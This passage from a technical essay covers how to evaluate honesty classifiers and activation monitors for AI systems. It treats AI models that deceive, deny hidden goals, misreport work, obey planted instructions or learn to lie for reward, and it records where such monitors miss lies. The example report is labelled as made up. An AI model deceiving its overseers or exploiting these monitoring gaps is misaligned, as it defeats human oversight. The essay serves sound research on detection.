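Recall depends only on the dishonest outputs, which are much scarcer. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 7 of 37 false reports (19%) at its 1% threshold. The 95% interval for its true recall runs from 9% to 34%.

That is a Wilson interval. The textbook alternative, the Wald interval, is recall ± 1.96·√(recall·(1 − recall)/n), where n is the number of positives (here, lies). *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) shows that the Wald interval does badly when n is small or recall is close to 0 or 1. With 30 positives and a recall of 88%, the Wald interval is 76% to almost 100%, while the Wilson interval is 72% to 96%. In simulations with high recall and fewer than 50 positives, the 95% Wald interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes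 only about 60%.

Anglin also calculates how many positives a study needs for a 95% interval of a given width:

| True recall | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many lies. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports similar figures, with an interval of about ±8.5 points for 100 positives when recall is near 85%. It suggests that finding enough positives may be the main problem when they are rare. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is a lie, a team would have to check about 100,000 ordinary outputs to find 100 lies.

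Prompting a model to lie yields more positives, but lies from the same scenario tend to be similar, so a classifier often catches most or misses most of them. If each scenario supplies B lies and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's results within a scenario, the effective number of lies is the total divided by 1 + ρ(B − 1). With ten scenarios, 30 lies from each, and a ρ of 0.1, the 300 lies carry about as much information as 77 independent ones.

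None of these intervals include the uncertainty that retraining adds. In the Gemini study, the choice of random seed for training a probe usually caused more variation than the limited size of the test set.

#### From two intervals to one precision

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows how uncertainty about recall and the FPR makes estimates of precision uncertain. If a threshold fixed in advance flags 43 of 100 lies and 10 of 10,000 honest outputs, the estimated precision at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 is 30%.

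| Source of uncertainty | 95% interval | Resulting precision |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of 43% | 34% to 53% | 25% to 35% |
| FPR of 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.18% | 19% to 47% |

The FPR contributes more of the uncertainty in precision than the recall does, even though it was measured on 10,000 honest outputs and the recall on 100 lies, because only ten honest outputs crossed the threshold. Combining the 95% intervals for the two rates gives a precision between about 15% and 52%, with roughly 90% confidence (0.95²). A reviewer could therefore expect from about one to more than five false alarms for each true one.

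### Intervals for the AUPRC

The AUPRC has its own sampling error. Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, compared four ways to calculate a 95% interval for it. The simplest treats the area like a proportion. If θ is the estimated AUPRC and n is the number of positives, then:

binomial interval = θ ± 1.96·√(θ(1 − θ)/n)

The formula uses the number of positives rather than the size of the whole test set because each positive adds one level of recall to the curve. For an AUPRC of 0.34 measured on 40 lies, the interval is 0.19 to 0.49.

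The binomial interval can go above 1. For an AUPRC of 0.95 and 20 lies, it runs from 0.85 to 1.05. The logit interval avoids this by calculating an interval for the log-odds, ln(θ / (1 − θ)), and converting its endpoints back to AUPRC values. The standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(nθ(1 − θ)). In the same case, the logit interval runs from 0.72 to 0.99.

The other two methods, the bootstrap and cross-validation, are more popular in machine learning. The bootstrap redraws the test set many times with replacement and measures how much the AUPRC varies. Ten-fold cross-validation measures the AUPRC separately on ten parts of the data. In simulations, both methods gave intervals that contained the true AUPRC less than 95% of the time, and for cross-validation the figure sometimes fell below 75%. The binomial and logit intervals consistently reached 95%.

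The resampling methods fail because AUPRC estimates are biased when there are few positives, and both methods reduce the number further. Ten-fold cross-validation on a test set with 20 positives leaves two in each fold. Some cross-validation intervals were still too unreliable with 10,000 cases, 1,000 of them positive.

These results come from simulated scores with 10% positives, so they are weaker evidence for rarer lies. The two simple formulas also ignore the number of honest outputs, which could matter a great deal when a team recomputes the AUPRC for a much lower prevalence. If each honest output in the test counts as 999, a few high-scoring ones can change the area substantially, but the formulas' intervals don't widen to reflect this.

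### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Gao tested what happens in four settings when a monitor with a good AUROC has to meet a false-alarm limit. None of the settings involves honesty classifiers, but the monitors work in much the same way. The table shows the versions that combine a probe on the model's activations with features of the visible text. "Negatives" are the independent cases used to set the threshold, and each threshold had to meet its false-alarm limit with 95% confidence.

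| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Negatives | AUROC | 5% limit: recall (actual FPR) | 10% limit: recall (actual FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | The input is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| LASR | The model will refuse | 372 | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | The agent will obey a planted instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20.0%) |
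| ST-WebAgentBench | The web agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao decided in advance that a usable monitor should catch at least 80% of positives at both limits, but acknowledges that this figure is arbitrary. None of the monitors met the requirement, and they fell short for different reasons.

In the first setting, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 and 64% recall at the 5% FPR limit. The equal-spread estimate for that AUROC is 78% recall at a true 5% FPR. The small calibration set probably explains much of the shortfall. With 69 negatives, the threshold had to be the highest negative score, and the actual FPR was only 0.7%, well below the limit. The equal-spread estimate at that FPR is 48% recall, so the monitor did better than its AUROC suggested.

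Skipping certification can push the FPR over the limit. On LASR, the activation-only probe had a recall of 78% and an FPR of 8.7% at the threshold certified for a 10% FPR limit. Setting the threshold without the safety margin raised recall to 81%, but it also raised the FPR to 11.4%.

#### None of 38 cases

In AgentDojo, the agent attempted each case ten times. Gao counted a case as a false alarm if any safe attempt scored above the threshold and as a detection if any unsafe attempt did, so one case could count as both.

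One monitor, a probe on activations averaged over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922. It detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt at the 5% false-positive limit, and four at the 10% limit. These figures describe slightly different tasks, because the AUROC is for single attempts and the detection rate is for whole cases. The number of positive cases was also two short of the audit's planned minimum of 40. Even so, the 95% interval for recall at the 5% limit extends only to about 9%.

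Two other AgentDojo monitors had the opposite problem. At the 10% limit, the main activation probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 negative cases (18.7%) and the combined monitor on 15 (20.0%). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. The sample-size formula guarantees nothing when the test cases differ from the calibration cases, as they did for the thresholds set on curated prompts in the previous section.

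The FPR can also be much higher on some tasks than it is overall. At the 5% limit, the monitor that read only the visible text had an FPR of 2.7% across AgentDojo but 14.3% on tasks involving Slack, the messaging service.

#### No threshold at all

ST-WebAgentBench had 23 independent negatives for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit or the 59 needed for 5%. No finite threshold could meet either limit with 95% confidence, so the monitors flagged nothing. Their FPR on the test was zero, which would look excellent in a results table, but Gao records that the monitors abstained.

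The shortage was easy to overlook because the test set alone had 2,237 scored steps. But those steps came from a small number of task templates, only 28 of which supplied negatives, and steps from the same template are not independent.

Gao also trained the LASR probe to maximize the partial AUC up to a 10% FPR. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its FPR dropped from 8.7% to 6.7%. This is only weak support for measuring only low FPRs, because Gao had already seen the test results and training for the 5% limit cut recall at that limit from 72% to 57%.

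### What counts as one alarm

A monitor may score every token, response or step, while a reviewer usually opens a whole session. The alarm unit is the item on which a team counts one alarm, and the FPR can vary greatly with the choice of unit.

Suppose each step of an honest session has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is 1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ:

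| Steps in the session | Share of honest sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

Errors within a session are rarely independent. An unusual topic might raise the scores of every step, so that false alarms cluster in a few sessions. If p is the FPR per step, the FPR per session must lie between these bounds whatever the dependence:

p ≤ FPR per session ≤ min(1, n·p)

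The lower bound applies when the same sessions set off every alarm, and the upper bound when no two alarms fall in the same session. For ten steps, each with a 5% FPR, the session FPR could be anything from 5% to 50%. More data on individual steps would not narrow this range, so the team has to count flagged sessions directly. If it has only step-level results, it can guarantee a session FPR of at most 1% over ten steps by keeping the step FPR at or below 0.1%.

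Longer sessions also require a stricter threshold, because the highest of many honest scores tends to be higher than a single one. Gao recalculated the AgentDojo results with different numbers of attempts per case. At the 5% limit, the text-only monitor caught 36% of positive cases with one attempt, 19% with three and 5% with ten. The drop is large, although the one-attempt figure comes from only 14 positive cases, and the cases that count as positive change with the number of attempts.

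The sample-size formula also assumes that alarm units are independent. A calibration set of 3,000 steps from 100 sessions has enough steps for a 0.1% per-step limit, but for a per-session limit it has only 100 units, too few to certify even 1%.

### Lies labelled as honest

Mislabelled lies can make even a perfect classifier look imprecise, as the previous section showed. For any classifier, if a share ε of the outputs labelled honest are in fact lies, then:

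measured FPR = (1 − ε)·FPR + ε·TPR

The running example's classifier has a true FPR of 0.1% and a recall of 43%. If 74 of 10,000 outputs labelled honest are really lies, it flags about 10 of the 9,926 honest outputs and 32 of the 74 lies. All 42 count as false positives, though about three-quarters are correctly flagged lies. The measured FPR is therefore 42 / 10,000, or about 0.42%, four times the true rate.

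A team that trusted this figure might raise the threshold until the measured FPR fell to 0.1%. The true FPR would then be about 0.003%, and recall would have dropped from 43% to 13%. A larger test set would not help, because the number of mislabelled lies would grow in proportion.

*FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Tittelfitz, 2023) reports the same effect in fraud detection, where undetected fraud is counted as legitimate. In its experiments, label errors inflated the measured FPR to as much as 2.9 times its true value.

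#### How noisy honesty labels are

The 74 mislabelled outputs in the example match the label error rate estimated for FIBS, the training dataset of Hollinsworth and colleagues. They compared its labels with the verdicts of Claude Fable 5 and estimated that 0.74% were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.57% to 0.99%. This rate covers lies and honest statements together, so the rate among honest labels alone could be higher or lower. FIBS is also an easy case, since most of its lies contradict something stated earlier in the same transcript.

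Labels are much less certain when they depend on what a model believes. Hopkins and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge, and it changed about 25% of their labels. It changed 46% of the labels for self-sycophancy, where a model judges a message differently if the message appears to be its own. GPT-5 was the best of the five judges they compared, but its agreement with a human annotator ranged from 60% on games to 100% on sycophancy. Most of these rates are based on ten examples, and a judge with a true agreement rate of 70% could still agree on all ten.

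The 25% is the share of labels that changed, so it doesn't measure how many errors remained. But if even 5% of the honest labels were wrong, a classifier with 43% recall would have a measured FPR of more than 2%. Nobody could tell from such data whether its true FPR was 1% or 0.01%.

The opposite error, labelling honest responses as lies, matters most when a team searches real traffic for lies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a labeller with an FPR of 0.1% will produce about as many false positives as true ones. If half of the "lies" in a test set were honest, the running example's recall would appear to be 22% instead of 43%. However, most of the false positives in the paper were borderline cases, and few were harmless content. Responses mislabelled as lies may often be borderline too.

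#### Correcting the labels

Correcting a test set by relabelling the honest outputs that the classifier scores as most like lies can make its measured FPR too low. Tittelfitz considers a team that knows the true number of positives and relabels the highest-scoring negatives until the total matches. He proves that this always underestimates the FPR or leaves it unchanged, and that no comparable method with the same number of labelling errors gives a lower estimate. The relabelling turns the honest outputs that the classifier wrongly scores highest into "lies", so they no longer count as false positives. The same could happen if a judge model cleaned the labels for its own test. Tittelfitz suggests having several weaker models, each trained on a different part of the data, vote on which labels to change.

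People can also check the alarms by hand. In the example, reading only the 42 flagged outputs out of 10,000 would show that about 32 were lies, which would bring the estimated FPR back to about 0.1%. This check would not find the other 42 mislabelled lies, which the classifier did not flag, so it can't correct an estimate of recall.

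## What an honesty classifier should report

A classifier that catches 43% of lies, with 30% of its alarms correct, may be excellent or useless, depending on how much harm a missed lie does and how much work a false alarm causes. Researchers who study medical decisions start from the consequences of each kind of error, use them to set the threshold, and then choose a measure that shows how good the resulting decisions are.

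### The threshold that follows from the costs

Suppose an output has a score of s. Leaving it unflagged risks missing a lie, so the expected cost is P(lie | s), the probability that an output with that score is a lie, times the cost of a missed lie. Flagging it risks a false alarm, so the expected cost is P(honest | s) times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when:

P(lie | s) · (cost of a missed lie) > P(honest | s) · (cost of a false alarm)

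Reviewers also spend time on true alarms, so the net harm of a missed lie is the harm it does minus the work that checking it would have taken.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the output is a lie are π / (1 − π) times the likelihood ratio of its score, which is how many times more common that score is among lies than among honest outputs. Putting this into the inequality gives the rule:

flag if likelihood ratio > ((1 − π) / π) · (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed lie)

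If one output in a thousand is a lie and a missed lie is as harmful as 20 false alarms, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 999 / 20, or about 50, to justify flagging an output. An output at that threshold has a 1 in 21 chance of being a lie. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent rule for classifiers that output accurate probabilities, which is to flag an output when its probability of being a lie exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a missed lie (here 1/21).

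The likelihood ratio at a threshold is also the slope of the ROC curve at that point. For most classifiers, the slope reaches 50 only near the left edge. The table shows the best FPR for the running example's classifier, which has an AUROC of 0.98, at different prevalences and costs.

| Prevalence | Missed lie costs 1 false alarm | Missed lie costs 20 | Missed lie costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.12% | 2.3% | 26% |
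| 1 in 1,000 | 0.006% | 0.26% | 7.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002% | 0.016% | 1.2% |

The FPR should be lower when lies are rarer and higher when a missed lie does more harm, so the two effects can cancel out. A tenfold drop in prevalence has almost the same effect as a tenfold drop in the harm from a missed lie. The case for measuring only FPRs below 1% therefore depends on a missed lie being less harmful than hundreds of false alarms. That is a reasonable assumption for a chatbot that exaggerates how carefully it checked a source, but perhaps not for an agent that conceals sabotage.

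Every choice of threshold implies how many false alarms are as bad as one missed lie, even though that ratio is hard to estimate directly. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, running this classifier at a 5% FPR makes sense only if a missed lie is as bad as about 570 false alarms. The ratio falls to 79 at a 1% FPR and 9 at a 0.1% FPR. A team that finds the ratio for its threshold absurd has reason to reconsider the threshold.

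### A million outputs

Suppose 1,000 of a million outputs are lies, and a missed lie is again as bad as 20 false alarms. The value of a threshold, measured in lies caught, is the number of lies it catches minus a twentieth of the number of false alarms it raises.

| FPR | Lies caught | False alarms | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 896 | 49,950 | −1,601 |
| 1% | 718 | 9,990 | 219 |
| 0.26% | 542 | 2,562 | 414 |
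| 0.1% | 426 | 999 | 376 |
| 0.01% | 208 | 100 | 203 |

At a 5% FPR, the classifier catches nine in ten lies, but the team would be better off not using it. The best threshold has an FPR of about 0.26% and a precision of only 17%. If the team required half of all alarms to be true, it would choose a much stricter threshold and get less value from the classifier.

The peak is fairly flat. Any FPR from 0.1% to 0.5% gives at least 90% of the best possible value, so a rough estimate of the costs is usually enough.

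The three detectors from the earlier comparison of low false-positive rates all have an AUROC of 0.98, but at their best thresholds the narrow one is worth 39 lies, the equal one 414 and the wide one 724.

### Net benefit

Dividing the net value by the number of outputs gives a measure called net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced for medical tests in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* writes it in terms of the two rates:

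net benefit = TPR · π − FPR · (1 − π) · w

w is the odds corresponding to the lowest probability of disease that would justify treatment. For the honesty classifier, w is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed lie, or 1/20. At its best threshold, the classifier has a net benefit of 0.000414, about 41% of the 0.001 (π) that a perfect classifier would achieve.

A decision curve plots a classifier's net benefit over a range of plausible trade-offs between false positives and false negatives, and compares it with treating everyone and treating no one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Doctors can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A common threshold for advanced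 surgery is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one.

Among 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, ADNEX correctly flagged 414 and wrongly flagged 164 at that threshold. Its net benefit was (414 − 164/9) / 894, or 0.443. Giving all 894 women advanced surgery would have given a net benefit of (434 − 460/9) / 894, or 0.428. Although ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, it was only slightly better than using no model at this threshold, because cancer was common and the doctors considered missing it much worse than unnecessary surgery.

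When lies are rare, the baseline to beat is usually flagging nothing, which has a net benefit of zero. Flagging all million outputs in the example would have a net benefit of −48,950 lies. A monitor is worth using only if its net benefit is positive.

Net benefit can identify the better model when other measures can't. A later article, also called *Decision curve analysis*, describes two models that predict prostate cancer. One had the higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61), but its probabilities were less accurate. A doctor can't tell from those two facts which model leads to better decisions, but net benefit measures this directly.

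#### Probabilities from a balanced training set

Decision curves use the classifier's own probabilities to decide what to flag, which is risky with honesty classifiers. Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of lies and honest statements, and such a probe reports probabilities as if half of all outputs were lies. Suppose the running example's classifier was trained this way, and a team flagged every output with a reported probability above 1/21. On a million outputs, its FPR of 34% would produce about 337,000 false alarms, and its net value would be about −15,800.

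Because the ranking is unaffected, the team can either divide the reported odds by 999 to reflect the real prevalence, or ignore the probabilities and search for the threshold with the lowest total cost. Van Calster and colleagues call the second approach expected cost.

The test set does not need a realistic share of lies either, because prevalence is a separate term in the formula. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) applies the method to case-control studies, in which researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to include. Most teams choose how many lies and honest outputs to include in much the same way.

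A more serious limitation is that net benefit weights every missed lie equally, even though a false claim about a web search and a denial of a hidden goal do different amounts of harm. A team can give each kind of lie its own weight and add up the results, but it then needs the recall for each kind.

### Averaging over uncertain costs

If the harm from each kind of error is uncertain, one can average performance over many possible values. The AUROC already does this in a way, but Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, objected to how it chooses the values. In the formula Flores and colleagues give for a classifier with accurate probabilities, the AUROC averages the loss from the classifier's decisions over many thresholds taken from its own scores. Two detectors tested on the same outputs can therefore be judged under different assumptions about how bad a missed lie is, although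 the harm doesn't depend on which detector is running.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same distribution of costs for every classifier. The distribution is over c, the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss, so c is 0.5 when the two costs are equal. Hand suggested Beta(2, 2), which is symmetric and peaks at 0.5, as the standard distribution, along with a second one based on the researcher's own view of the problem.

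*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) calls these assumptions arbitrary. For rare lies, that criticism is justified, at least for the standard choice, Beta(2, 2), which gives less than 1% of its weight to cases where a missed lie is at least 20 times as bad as a false alarm. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposes a standard distribution that depends on class imbalance. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, it raises that share to about 9%, but most of the weight still falls on trade-offs that few monitoring teams would accept.

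Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) defend the H-measure as a way to account for context without committing to one exact cost ratio. That works if the team supplies its own distribution over cost ratios. Flores and colleagues propose a simpler version that averages only over a plausible range of ratios. If a team believes a missed lie is as bad as 10 to 100 false alarms, the best FPR in the running example lies between about 0.12% and 1.2%, and the classifier's performance outside that range doesn't matter.

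### What the medical guidance recommends

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures for medical prediction models. They asked whether each one rewards a model for giving the correct probabilities. They also asked whether it either sticks to statistical performance or takes proper account of costs. Seventeen measures met both conditions and only the F₁ score met neither. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), which recommends four things as essential:

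- the AUROC
- a plot of predicted probabilities against observed frequencies
- a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, with a decision curve
- a plot of the scores for each class

In their guidance, Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUROC for rare events. They see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", because it measures only how well a model separates the two classes and does not account for the consequences of errors. For the same reason, they add, no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

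Critics of the AUPRC advise against it because it has no clear interpretation, depends on prevalence and leaves out true negatives. The last point is weaker than it looks, because anyone who knows the test set's size and prevalence can calculate the true negatives from precision and recall. Their better argument is that the AUPRC mixes ranking with usefulness without an explicit weight for the harm of a false alarm. A team that wants to measure usefulness can report net benefit, which makes that weight explicit.

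They also reject the partial AUC, arguing that a tolerable FPR depends on prevalence and recall and so can't be fixed in advance. The range in the table of best FPRs, from 0.0002% to 26%, supports this. But an FPR limit isn't arbitrary if it's based on how many false alarms a team's reviewers can handle.

The guidance is for decisions about individual patients, and in its main example almost half of the patients had cancer. Whether a patient needs advanced surgery doesn't normally depend on other patients' scores, but in a monitoring system with a limited number of reviewers, whether someone reads an output depends on how suspicious the other outputs look.

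### Measures for four uses

Flores and colleagues base their recommendations on this difference. They ask whether each decision is independent or all decisions share a fixed quota, and whether the team knows the threshold when it chooses a classifier.

| | Independent decisions | A fixed quota of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or quota known | Net benefit | Precision and recall within the quota |
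| Threshold or quota uncertain | Brier score or log loss | AUROC or AUPRC |

(The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, and log loss penalizes confident errors more heavily.)

Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences. Accuracy is equivalent to net benefit when false positives and false negatives are weighted equally, which would be an odd assumption for a lie detector.

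#### Comparing detectors in research

Researchers who want to know whether a model's activations contain signs of lying have no quota or error weights in mind, so the AUROC suits them. If they also suggest that a detector could serve as a monitor, they need to report recall at a low FPR, preferably at more than one.

Tehabsim and colleagues give an example from jailbreak detection. On Llama 2, the MTK detector had an AUROC of 0.94 for one family of jailbreaks, but it caught 11% of them at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. At a target FPR of 1%, none of the detectors that read a model's internal state caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average across twelve families, even though their average AUROCs reached 0.96.

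#### Screening all traffic with limited reviewers

A team that can read only a fixed number of alarms should rank the outputs, read from the top, and report precision and recall at the point where it has to stop. In the running example, if reviewers can read 1,000 alarms per million outputs, about 374 of those alarms are lies. Precision and recall are both about 37% because there are also 1,000 lies per million outputs.

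The cost-based threshold still helps decide how many reviewers to hire. It would raise about 3,100 alarms per million, so a team that reads only 1,000 would gain from more staff. Beyond 3,100, reading another alarm would, on average, cost more than it returned.

#### Auditing one model

An auditor who wants to know whether a particular model lies at all needs to catch only one of its lies. If the model tells m lies and the classifier catches each independently with probability r, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ. A sample of 20,000 outputs with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 would contain about 20 lies. At an FPR of 0.01%, the running example's classifier catches only 21% of lies, but it would have a 99% chance of catching at least one of those 20 and would raise about two false alarms.

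However, one model's lies are often similar. If the classifier catches only 2% of the kind this model tells, the chance of finding any falls to about 33%. The most useful figure for an audit is therefore recall on the kind of lie under suspicion, at an FPR low enough for someone to investigate every alarm, because without it an audit that finds no lies is weak evidence of honesty.

#### Labelling training data

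Developers can also use a lie detector while training a model. They often train language models on judgments about which of two responses is better, and if the judge is easy to fool, the model learns that convincing lies earn rewards. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested a method called SOLiD, which runs a probe over the responses and sends those the probe flags to an expensive, trustworthy judge. A cheap judge handles the rest.

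The team simulated both judges. When the probe missed a lie, the cheap judge preferred the lie to a truthful response about 73% of the time. When the probe flagged the lie, the trustworthy judge preferred it only about 12% of the time. The team trained a reward model on these preferences, then used it to train the language model.

The main measure was the undetected deception rate, the share of the trained model's responses that were deceptive and that the probe missed. With a threshold that caught 99% of the lies in the training data, this rate was 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. Training changes what the model writes, so the team had to measure the trained model itself rather than infer its rate from the 99% recall on the training data. The AUROC was above 0.98 for every model size and could not have shown these undetected deception rates.

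A model with a low undetected deception rate may still lie in ways the probe can detect, so a developer would need to report the total deception rate as well.

The second measure was the false positive rate on truthful responses, because every truthful response that is flagged goes to the expensive judge. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes trained on DolusChat, the dataset used to train the language model, with probes trained on other datasets of true and false statements. All the probes caught 90% of the lies.

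| Probe's training data | FPR with Llama | FPR with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | Not reported |

Half of the responses in this test were lies, so the cost rule gives a looser threshold than it would for monitoring. In ordinary training data, lies would probably be much rarer. If 1% of responses were lies, a probe with 90% recall and an FPR of 0.3% would send 1.2% of all responses to the expensive judge. With an FPR of 43%, it would send 43% of them, which would remove most of the savings.

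A cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, rejects every flagged response without a second opinion. A false positive then teaches the model that an honest answer was bad, rather than just wasting money. In the team's tests, this variant did about as well as the original, even when the probe flagged roughly half of the truthful responses in one case. Hollinsworth and colleagues still warn that a high false positive rate could undermine it. The warning is sensible because every comparison in the tests paired a truthful response with a deceptive one, which is rare in real training data.

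### An example report

The table below is a made-up report for an honesty classifier that performs like the running example. The test set has 400 lies and 100,000 honest responses. Figures in brackets are 95% intervals, except those for precision, which combine the intervals for recall and the FPR.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Alarm unit | One response |
| Honest responses | Replies to real users' questions; 2% are hard negatives, such as truthful denials of wrongdoing |
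| Threshold | The 84th highest score among 100,000 other honest responses, which keeps the FPR below 0.1% with 95% confidence |
| AUROC | 0.98 (0.97 to 0.99) |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 72% (67% to 76%) |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 43% (38% to 48%) |
| FPR at the chosen threshold | 0.084% (0.068% to 0.104%); 0.05% on ordinary responses and 1.75% on hard negatives |
| False alarms per million responses | About 840 (680 to 1,040) |
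| Recall at the chosen threshold | 41% (36% to 46%) |
| Recall on false claims about tools | 59% (52% to 66%), from 200 lies |
| Recall on misreported work | 30% (23% to 38%), from 140 lies |
| Recall on denials of a hidden goal | 5% (2% to 14%), from 60 lies |
| Precision if 1 in 100 responses is a lie | 83% (78% to 87%) |
| Precision if 1 in 1,000 is | 33% (26% to 40%) |
| Precision if 1 in 10,000 is | 5% (3% to 6%) |
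| Label check | People read all 84 flagged honest responses and found no lies among them |

The report gives recall at 1% and 0.1% so that readers can compare the classifier with others. It also gives recall at the chosen threshold, which shows what to expect in use and is slightly lower because the threshold includes a safety margin.

The results by type of lie affect the assessment of the classifier most. It catches almost no denials of a hidden goal, even though its overall recall of 41% looks respectable. Overall recall also depends on how many lies of each type the team collected. If half of the lies in real use were denials of a hidden goal and the other two types made up a quarter each, recall would be about 25%.

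A reader who has a different prevalence, or who weighs missed lies against false alarms differently, can work out the consequences from the table. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, if a missed lie is as bad as 20 false alarms, the chosen threshold has a net value of about 366 lies per million responses. The best possible value is 414, so the team would gain little by changing the threshold. If a missed lie were as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the team should choose a much looser threshold.

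### Three checklists from 2026

Several of the 2026 papers on monitoring end with advice on what to report. They are about related problems, but their recommendations overlap a good deal with the example.

| Item | Abbasi and colleagues (hijacked agents) | Tehabsim and colleagues (jailbreaks) | Gao (activation monitors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Yes, with other measures | Yes, as a complement | Only as evidence of ranking |
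| Recall and FPR | At a fixed threshold | At target FPRs of 1% and 5% | At a threshold with a statistical guarantee |
| Precision at stated prevalences | Yes, such as 1% to 10% | No | No |
| Results by type of positive | Yes | Yes | Not a separate item |
| Source or mix of negatives | Yes | Yes, resembling real traffic | Yes, for setting the threshold |
| Alarm unit | No | No | Yes |
| Cost of alarms | No | No | Yes |
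| Comparison with a simpler detector | Yes | No | Yes |

All three ask researchers to set the threshold without using the test data, and none accepts the AUROC as sufficient by itself.

Gao's eight-item list is the most demanding. One item is when the monitor reads the score, since an alarm raised after an agent has acted may be too late to prevent harm. Gao also separates three claims a researcher might make. The weakest is that a probe can read the relevant information from a model's activations, the next is that it predicts better than a detector limited to visible text, and the strongest is that its alarms are reliable enough to act on. None of the four settings in the audit supported the strongest claim.

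Two items from these lists would be worth adding to the example report. One is the score of a simple text classifier on the same test, because a word-frequency model that did as well as the detector would suggest that the lies and honest responses differ in style. The other is how much the results vary with the examples used to build the detector. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed only the reference prompts that MTK compares new prompts with, its detection rate for one family of jailbreaks on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%.
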